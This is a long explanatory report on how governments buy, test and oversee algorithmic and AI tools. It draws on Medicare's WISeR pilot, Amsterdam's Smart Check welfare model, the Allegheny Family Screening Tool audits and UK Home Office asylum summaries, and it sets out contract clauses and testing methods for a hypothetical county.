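EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October. The first batch showed that two companies had refused over 20,000 requests in three months, and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days when the target was 72 hours. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software would not be complete or fully tested in time. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have cost it its fees. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits, and some described patients in severe pain.

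The second batch contained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarises them for Newsweek:

| Company and state | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Accepted responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes |
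| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a rushed start and technical faults; said the clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Website for requests still not working after an extension | No written reply in the release |

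The letters show that CMS was supervising its vendors, and the agency threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. They do not establish that anyone lost needed treatment. The public learned of the letters at least seven months after CMS sent them, and only because of a lawsuit. A contract could require the agency to publish every warning it sends to a vendor.

Approval rates are weaker evidence than they look. Think Global Health reported that EFF's lawsuit put approvals in Texas at 62 percent at first and 84 percent after human review, compared with more than 92 percent in Medicare's privately run plans. The head of the CMS division behind WISeR said he expected some difference early on, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. CMS also chose these procedures because it suspected doctors overused them, which would lower approvals even if every decision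 were correct. Audit results and appeal outcomes would be much better evidence.

Delays are easier to document. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received in about two. The hospitals have an interest in looser rules, but the delays are consistent with status reports written by Medicare's regular claims contractors.

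It isn't clear what kind of AI the companies use. The GAO decision describes it only as technology "like AI or machine learning". According to Think Global Health, an unnamed engineer at one of the companies said it performed much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. The six companies' applications, which EFF has also published, may have more detail. Until someone establishes what the software is, WISeR is evidence about payment terms and rushed launches, but not about how well frontier models judge medical requests.

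Accounts also differ on who makes the decisions. CMS says the companies' clinicians make the refusals, while the engineer claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions. The GAO concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. A contract should name the person who decides, so that a patient knows whom to challenge.

### Federal rules for buying AI

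Two memos from the White House budget office govern how US agencies buy AI. M-25-22, issued in April 2025 alongside the memo on high-impact AI, applies to new tenders from October 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. It covers several of the problems described above:

- A vendor may not train its commercial models on the government's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.
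- Agencies must guard against dependence on one vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data and by getting clear prices.
- Contracts for high-impact AI must let the agency meet its duties to test and monitor the system.
- Vendors should tell the agency before they add new AI features to a product it already uses.

The last of these addresses AI that arrives in a software update. But like M-25-21, the memo excludes everyday commercial products with AI built in.

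Memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers only large language models. It carries out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI" and requires vendors to follow two principles. A model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it should not favour an ideology unless the user asks it to. Agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical material such as the model's weights.

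This approach relies heavily on documents that vendors write about themselves, and the study of the GovAI forms suggests these may not be enough. Ideological neutrality is also harder to test than accuracy, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Still, a federal auditor can use the memo to ask for a model's documentation, and an agency that never obtained it has no good excuse.

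In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, published a draft standard clause for AI contracts. The draft barred vendors from training on government data and required them to report security incidents quickly. It also gave the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose, regardless of the vendor's own policies. Because this was a draft, an auditor needs to read an agency's signed contract to see which terms apply.

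### The one-dollar year

GSA has also arranged very low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. Google followed at 47 cents per agency, and xAI at 42 cents for 18 months.

There are good arguments for such offers. Agencies can find out whether a product is useful before spending much on it, and GSA can negotiate better terms than a small agency could alone. Staff with an approved chatbot also have less reason to paste case files into an unapproved one.

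But an offer like this takes away one of a legislature's main controls, because it can't refuse money that nobody has requested. Suppose the invented county accepts a free year for 60 staff, after which the price is $40 a month each, or $28,800 a year. If the county holds tenders only for purchases above $50,000, the council may never vote on the contract. By the end of the free year, staff will have written standing instructions for that particular model and stopped doing some tasks by hand, so leaving will be harder. The county should therefore agree on the second-year price before the free year begins, and put the free trial through the same review as a paid contract.

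### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Vendors of frontier models also set rules for how customers may use them. In 2026 those rules led to litigation between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. President Trump then banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth designated it a risk to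 the military's supply chain. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose without needing a supplier's permission. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government. Anthropic replied that it had only sought safeguards against the two uses, and that the government was punishing it for stating its views in public.

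Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled mostly in the company's favour. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports her findings that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company proper notice and failed to follow the required procedure. She noted that officials were meanwhile discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some individual agencies.

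A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the second designation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. The decision left Judge Lin's ruling in place because it concerned a different law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering further review.

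Neither ruling gives vendors a right to decide what the government does with AI. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but she objected to the punishment that followed. The courts also did not decide whether the two uses Anthropic prohibited should be legal.

### Who should set the limits

A vendor's rules have some advantages. The company knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and it can act faster than a legislature. Its rules may be the only restriction where no law applies. But the vendor is unelected, and it can change its rules to win a contract. An agency that dislikes one company's limits can also buy from another.

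An agency, unlike its supplier, answers to elected officials, so a government can reasonably object when a supplier tries to control its decisions. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" protects people only as far as existing law does, and that law often predates the technology. It also doesn't stop an agency from adopting new lawful uses, such as going from summarising histories to ranking families.

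Legislatures have the best claim to set limits, but they have to notice the problem and agree on a response. CMS launched WISeR without submitting it to Congress, arguing that the announcement was only guidance. In May 2026 the GAO decided that the announcement was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding the programme, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

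The most sensible arrangement is for the legislature or council to decide which uses are acceptable, the agency to write them into the contract as a closed list, and the vendor to explain what its model can't do reliably. If a vendor warns that its model is unfit for a task, an overseer should treat the warning as evidence about safety, even if the agency considers it a commercial nuisance. When the law sets no limit on a serious use, a vendor's refusal can give the legislature time to act, but it is a poor substitute for a statute.

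### Clauses worth insisting on

The following wording is a starting point for a lawyer. The right-hand column gives a case in which each clause could have helped.

| Subject | Clause | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The agency may use the model only for the listed tasks. A new task involving individual cases needs written approval from the council. | An office chatbot turning into a way to rank families |
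| Test access | The agency, its auditor and experts they appoint may test the exact version in use, before launch and afterwards, and publish the results. | Innovaccer going live with software it had not fully tested |
| Logs | The vendor records each input, output, model version and set of standing instructions, and keeps them until every deadline for appeal has passed. | A court depending on one official's spreadsheet to learn what ChatGPT had said about humanities grants |
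| Model changes | The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version running until the agency has tested the new one. | A new model writing family histories before anyone has compared it with the old one |
| Appeals | The vendor may not use trade secrecy to withhold information from someone challenging a decision, or from the body hearing the challenge. | Teachers in Houston being unable to check the secret formula behind their scores |
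| Payment | No payment depends on whether a decision favours the person concerned. | WISeR's reward for refusals |
| Exit and data return | The vendor returns all data, instructions and logs in a usable format, deletes its copies and honours a renewal price fixed at the start. | Agencies having to drop Claude in 2026 without a plan, or facing a sudden price rise after a free year |

Vendors will resist some of these terms, because test results may embarrass them and running an old model for one customer costs money. A company that resells another firm's model can't promise 60 days' notice unless the developer has promised it the same, so the county should ask to see that promise. The logs pose a privacy risk, so the county should keep them on its own systems where possible.

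One county has little bargaining power against a company with millions of customers. Several hundred public bodies acting together have more, and the GovAI Coalition already gives them a way to do that. If they all required test access and logs, a vendor would have to agree or give up selling to local government. If no vendor will let a county acting alone test the model or keep the logs, the county can still refuse to buy and spend the money on call screeners instead.

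Someone also has to enforce the clauses. CMS had the power to withhold payment from its vendors and began issuing warnings within weeks, but it had already declined to delay the launch. For the invented county, the simplest term may be the safest, with the contract starting only after the model has passed the county's own test.

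## Testing before real cases are affected

A test lets the county find out how often a tool is wrong, and about whom, before its mistakes affect a family. The test has to be demanding. Amsterdam spent years building and checking its welfare model, but the model still failed in its first three months of live use. Records the city gave Lighthouse Reports show which problems the checks caught and which they missed.

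### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first reading of new welfare applications. Staff were already reading each application and passing doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted fewer people sent to investigators, problems found in a larger share of those who were sent, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

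The model used 15 facts about each applicant, called features. The data came from municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. No feature directly recorded gender or racial background, though the designers knew that some might correlate with them. They chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a model that learns from data but adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

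The developers trained the model on the city's past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias. The training cases were also unusual in that more than half carried the label, whereas staff ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people.

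The city then ran a trial that had no consequences for applicants. The model scored applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, and specialists re-examined the ones it flagged. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff it was supposed to improve on.

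### Four ways to count the same mistakes

Those comparisons use one measure of error, and others give a different picture. Lighthouse Reports published four for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
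| False positive rate | Among people it should not flag, how many does it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | Among people it flags, how many should it have left alone? | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. A critic of the model could accurately quote the false positive rate, while a defender could accurately quote the false discovery rate.

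The reason is the share of each group that merited investigation, which the table omits but which can be calculated from the error rates. Out of every 10,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flags 1,768, or 43.88 percent of those who did not merit investigation. That means 1,768 ÷ 0.4388, or 4,029 people, did not merit investigation and the other 5,971 (59.7 percent) did. Out of every 10,000 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flags 1,370, or 25.86 percent of those who did not merit investigation. The same calculation gives 5,298 who did not merit investigation and 4,702 (47.0 percent) who did.

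| Of 10,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Rightly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

These rates reflect the judgement of city staff and are far too high to describe ordinary applicants, so they don't measure how many immigrants cheat.

When the underlying rates differ, the four measures cannot all be equal. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that the model should leave alone:

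- Non-Dutch: 43.88% × 40.29% = 17.68%
- Dutch: 25.86% × 52.98% = 13.70%

Because the share of applicants who had done nothing wrong differs between the groups, the false positive share and the chance of flagging such an applicant cannot both be equal across groups unless the model wrongly flags nobody. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.70 percent for everyone, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one.

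Making the flags equally reliable doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose that in both groups the model caught 60 percent of the people it should flag, and a third of its flags were wrong. It would then wrongly flag 44 percent of the non-Dutch applicants it should have left alone and 27 percent of the Dutch ones, only because the underlying rates differ between the groups.

Better accuracy can narrow every gap between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A model that made no mistakes would wrongly flag no one in either group, and the shares it flagged would differ by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for Smart Check. But a developer who only shifts errors from one group to another will usually make some measure worse.

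Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that the city should spread this burden evenly. It saw the false discovery rate as mostly a matter of efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive rate comes closer to what an honest applicant would want to know. An overseer should make the agency choose and justify its measure before anyone sees the results. The agency should also publish the four counts in the second table for every group it tests, so that anyone can calculate all the measures.

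### The correction and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion.

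The correction worked by the city's measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the disparity also widened for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and its flags now led to investigations. The bias reversed, and the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model in late November.

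Investigations probably rose because the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. In the second table, the model catches 44 percent of the Dutch applicants it should flag and wrongly flags 26 percent of the rest. Suppose those rates held for 10,000 hypothetical new applicants, of whom only 700 merited investigation. The model would flag 311 of the 700 and about 2,405 of the other 9,300, so 89 percent of its flags would be wrong, compared with 40 percent in the table. A test on an unusual mix of cases can make a tool look much more reliable than it will be in practice, so agencies should test it on the ordinary mix.

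The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and raising the threshold might not have fixed it. The city also made its pilot harder to interpret by having the model replace staff for every first reading. If it had randomly assigned half the applications to staff, it could have compared the model with staff over the same three months.

Smart Check harmed some people, since investigators looked into applicants who had done nothing wrong. But the city found the problem within months because it had collected the figures. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. An overseer who hears that a tool "shows no evidence of bias" should ask when it was tested and what the counts were.

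### An outside audit of the Allegheny tool

Amsterdam's tests compared outcomes for different groups. To audit the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation of statisticians, instead changed the tool to see what difference each design choice made.

The county supplied anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables for each family. It also supplied the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of scores from early 2021. Few outside auditors get this much access. The auditors mainly examined the version of the tool in use in July 2021.

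One choice the auditors examined was showing screeners a single result for the whole household. Most individual scores were about equally common among Black and non-Black children. But when the county's rules converted those scores into household labels, they marked 33 percent of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured it for households, which is how the county uses the tool, they sometimes found lower accuracy and more false positives.

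They also retrained the model without certain records. On the county's own test, which compares pairs of children, the retrained model got 73.9 percent of pairs right with every variable included. Without juvenile probation records it got 73.7 percent, or two fewer pairs in a thousand. Those records appear in 27 percent of referrals involving Black households and 9 percent of the rest. Parents can never change entries that record whether a person has ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits, and dropping all of those entries also lowered the result by two pairs in a thousand.

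Behavioural health records raised a similar concern. The auditors found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public mental health or addiction services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them. Removing these records from the training data barely affected accuracy either.

The audit is strong evidence that the county could have left out some sensitive records with almost no loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence that leaving them out would have closed the racial gap. On referrals covering five or more people, the tool recommended investigating Black households 17.4 percentage points more often than others, and dropping the permanent markers reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. The ACLU also warned that its data differed slightly from the developers' data.

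Some summaries of the audit overstate its findings. Despite its title, HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* concludes only that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents. It also lists race among the factors in the score, although race is not an input. The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published.

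### Past cases with agreed answers

The county can change a frontier model's inputs and study its outputs, even though an auditor can't retrain the vendor's model with one kind of record left out. To judge the outputs, the county needs a set of past cases for which people have already decided what a good output contains.

For the invented county's family histories, that means choosing closed referrals and having two experienced caseworkers read each complete file. Each caseworker lists the facts that the history must include, without seeing the other's list or the model's version. They then compare lists and settle their differences. At three hours a file, two people reading 300 files would need 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one employee, but the county can reuse the cases every time the model changes.

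A Canadian study shows why the answers need this much care. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large child welfare agency that wanted to know why some cases lasted so long. Each family had a plan listing activities, such as managing a father's anger. The researchers asked a language model whether each case note showed progress on an activity. They chose 25 cases from each of four duration bands, 100 in all, and the lead author labelled all 6,031 notes by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

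| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as progress | Relevant notes that it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on longer cases, where a busy screener would most want help. Some of its mistakes were technical. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model counted general notes about safety. It also failed to recognise a local hospital's initials as a sign that a mother was receiving mental health care.

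Other disagreements had no clear right answer. One plan called for the parents to work with a mediator. The parents were fighting, so the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. The researchers' partners at the agency saw reasons for and against counting that as progress.

The model was Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The researchers used a version small enough to run on their own machines, so no records left them. A current frontier model would probably avoid many of the technical mistakes, but it could not settle what counts as progress when the agency's own staff disagree. If a test marks such cases as either right or wrong, its results will look more precise than they are. The county should therefore publish how often its two readers agreed before they compared lists.

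The test should also include cases from every length band, as this study did, because an average over mostly short files would hide poor results on long ones. Reviewers need to read the whole file even when the output looks fine. Amsterdam's specialists re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, and a check limited to those cannot find the ones it missed. Similarly, reading only a written history that the model produced will not reveal the facts it left out.

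### What a clean result proves

Suppose the county runs the model on 300 randomly chosen past cases and finds no serious errors. The model could still make serious errors in 1 percent of cases. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent. Across the county's 10,000 referrals a year, a 1 percent error rate would mean seriously faulty histories for about 100 families.

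At a true rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of a clean test rises to 22 percent, and 50 families a year would be affected. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a test of *n* random cases finds no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is probably below one in a thousand, the county would need about 3,000 clean cases.

The rule leaves more uncertainty about small groups. If 30 of the 300 families needed an interpreter and the model made no errors on their files, its true error rate for such families could still be nearly 10 percent. The county should test extra cases from the groups it is worried about and report each group's results separately.

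A county doesn't have to read 3,000 files before it can use anything. A test of 300 would quickly expose a tool that fails one time in ten, but it can't show that serious errors are rare enough to ignore. Someone should decide in advance how many faulty histories a year the county will accept.

### Running it again, rewording it and swapping details

Because a language model's answers can vary from run to run, one run per case is not enough. Suppose the model leaves out a grandmother who could take the children in on one run in five. A single run would miss this problem 80 percent of the time, three runs about half the time, and ten runs only 11 percent of the time. So the county should run at least part of its test set ten times and count the essential facts that appear in some runs but not others. Ten runs on 300 files still cover only 300 families, so they count as 300 cases under the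 rule of three, not 3,000.

Small changes to the standing instructions can also alter results. Moon and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the one that gave the most accurate and relevant answers. An agency will naturally do the same, but if it picks the wording that does best on its test cases, its score on those cases will overstate the model's performance. The county can avoid this by developing the instructions on one set of files and testing them on another. It should then try a few rewordings that keep the meaning, such as "contact with the agency" in place of "involvement with the agency". If the histories change in substance, the model is so sensitive to wording that every edit to the instructions needs a new test.

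The third check is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the output changes. Rickman (2025) did this at the London School of Economics in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using records of older people receiving care from a London council. Software changed the person's gender in each record, for example from Mrs Smith to Mr Smith, and kept everything else the same. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched, which left 617 pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

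Two of the models dated from 2019 and served as a baseline. The other two were small open models from 2024. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender, but Google's Gemma used "unable" 373 times about men and 276 times about women, and described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once. In one pair, a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the identical record had "subsequent health complications".

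Gemma left out or softened details when the record was about a woman, which no check for false statements would catch. It mostly did not make things up. Rickman found 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million chances across the four models. Care managers decide who gets help, and how soon, partly from descriptions like Gemma's. Rickman did not test whether they would have decided differently, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

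Llama 3 had also cleaned up all the records and written the swapped versions, which may have made them easier for it to summarise consistently. The records were only 200 to 500 words long. The measuring tools needed checking too, and Rickman dropped one tone-scoring program because it rated records differently when only the person's gender changed.

The most useful lesson for the invented county is that it can't rely on a study of some other model, because two models of the same generation and similar size can differ this much. It can copy the method by swapping a mother's and a father's roles, or by changing names that suggest an ethnic background. But Rickman had to exclude records that mentioned domestic violence, because a swapped version would not describe a comparable situation. In child protection those cases often matter most, and people will have to read them one by one.

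### Testing the tool that staff will use

The British Home Office tested its asylum summariser with officials at work. In the first round of the pilot, in May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers received AI summaries of interview transcripts and 15 did not. In a second round that autumn, 45 received summaries and 15 did not. Officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32 percent reduction in time, and a sample check found that the quality of their decisions was about the same.

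Unlike Amsterdam, the Home Office kept a comparison group throughout. But specialists had already removed the faulty 9 percent of summaries, so the finding about decision quality applies only to summaries that passed an expert check. If the department stops checking every summary, officials will be using worse summaries than those in the pilot.

The evaluation has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. The two units took part because they were available. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but there were too few cases to test every group. The evidence that officials did not rely too heavily on the summaries came from 11 interviews, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring and a fuller study after any wider launch.

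The summariser began operating on 27 April 2026. A ministerial answer the next day, published by Parallel Parliament, described the approach to evaluating it as still "being set out". Specialists then checked 203 summaries between April and July, covering roughly 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026) reports that 22 percent failed the first assessment. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed that too, which is 15 percent of the original sample.

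Both figures are well above the pilot's 9 percent, and with a sample of 203, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the specialists may have used different standards. The newer standard seems lenient about serious omissions. Its marking form has five criteria, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article based partly on the department's disclosures. A summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know a case or give it a low score for consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score there can't fail it.

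Under that rule, a summary could pass even if it left out the event that caused someone to flee. In the county's test, a missing essential fact should count as a failure, just as a false one does.

### A new test for every version

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the model behind the live summariser as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* says only that the pilot version was based on GPT-4, and according to Illingworth, no published government document names the model. So outsiders can't tell whether the Home Office tested the version it later gave staff.

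All three evaluations tested models from 2024 or earlier. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the error rates are a poor guide to how a model the county bought today would perform. The same types of error may persist, though. Illingworth also tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and found that the false statements had gone but the omissions remained. That is one writer's test on another subject, but it fits what Rickman found in Gemma's summaries.

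The county should rerun its 300 cases whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone significantly edits the standing instructions. Most of the work is already done because the lists of essential facts don't change, but staff have to mark the new histories, ideally mixed with the old ones so that staff don't know which version wrote each one. They should look closely at any case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, even if the average has improved. The county should also withhold some of the cases from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust its product to do well on them.

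After testing the model on past cases, the county tries it on current ones. For a month or two, the model writes histories for incoming referrals, and reviewers see these histories but screeners don't. This reveals problems that tests on old files can't, such as a records system that sends the model only half the file. Screeners should start using the histories only after this trial. The county should choose the referrals for this step at random and handle the rest in the usual way for comparison.

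The county can also use the past cases to measure how often staff make errors without the model. It can ask screeners to write their own histories of some of these cases in the time they normally have, and mark those histories by the same rules as the model's. If the screeners leave out an essential fact in 20 percent of cases and the model does so in 5 percent, there is a strong case for using the model, unless its failures mainly affect one group of families.

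## Whether caseworkers can correct the tool

Even a well-tested model will be wrong about some families. Agencies usually promise that a caseworker will catch these mistakes, because a person makes the final decision. To do that, the caseworker has to notice that the output is wrong and feel free to depart from it, and a written policy doesn't guarantee either.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide it into two kinds of error. A call screener makes an omission error by closing a worrying referral because the tool gave it a low score, and a commission error by sending an investigator because the tool gave a high score, even though the file shows that the danger has passed. Some people show the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful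 tool after seeing it make a mistake. Earlier experiments suggest that time pressure and complicated tasks, both common at child protection hotlines, make automation bias worse.

### When the Allegheny tool showed wrong scores

A fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. After the tool launched in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zero, including queries about a family's history with child protection. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's data system. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

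De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 discretionary referrals from before and after the launch. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but the true score was higher, staff investigated almost 60 percent of referrals, compared with about 30 percent of other referrals with the same displayed scores. Staff investigated referrals that should have carried the "mandatory" flag about equally often whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

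Staff were often right to worry about families whose scores were understated. Among families investigated after a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The investigators never saw the score, so it couldn't have influenced their decisions.

Staff were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals that the tool flagged as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified on other grounds, but the flag clearly influenced staff even when it was wrong.

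Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same imbalance after accounting for the allegations, the children's ages and the supervisor on duty. Compared with a correct score of the same size, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while one that was too high reduced it by less than 4. They suggest that staff care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. If so, human review is better at protecting children whose risk the tool underestimates than parents it wrongly flags.

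They also compared 11 screeners who had done the job before the tool arrived with 16 who started afterwards. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for the experienced group and 1.1 for the newer one. Between the lowest score of 1 and the highest of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for the experienced group and 21 for the newer one. Experience made no detectable difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. Still, an agency that has used a tool for ten years may have few people left who learned to do the job without it.

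The screeners' corrections did not repair the software. Cheng and Chouldechova report that the fault lasted until February 2019, although another research team treats the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017. Either way, staff worked around wrong scores for well over a year. If someone had looked for a pattern in the screeners' disagreements with the scores, the county might have found the fault sooner.

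### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Other studies of how the tool affects racial gaps have produced results that can look contradictory. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool was never meant to work alone, so the researchers had to invent a rule that every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated.

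Just before the researchers presented the paper, the county told them their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. The table's figures are based on the corrected data and come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
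|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (from January 2015) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical, same period) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held after the data were corrected, but the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it did not. In the original data, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using it did so for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool got 48.4 percent right and staff got 50.4 percent, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as right if a court later removed the child or someone soon made another report.

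The size of the hypothetical gap also depends on the cut-off. The team chose 15 partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as staff ordered. In the corrected data, however, that cut-off would have led to investigations of 59 percent of Black and white children combined, compared with the 47 percent staff investigated. When the team tried every cut-off from 10 to 20 on the original data, staff always had the smaller gap, so the direction of the finding is probably right. But only one of those cut-offs gave a wider gap than 15 did.

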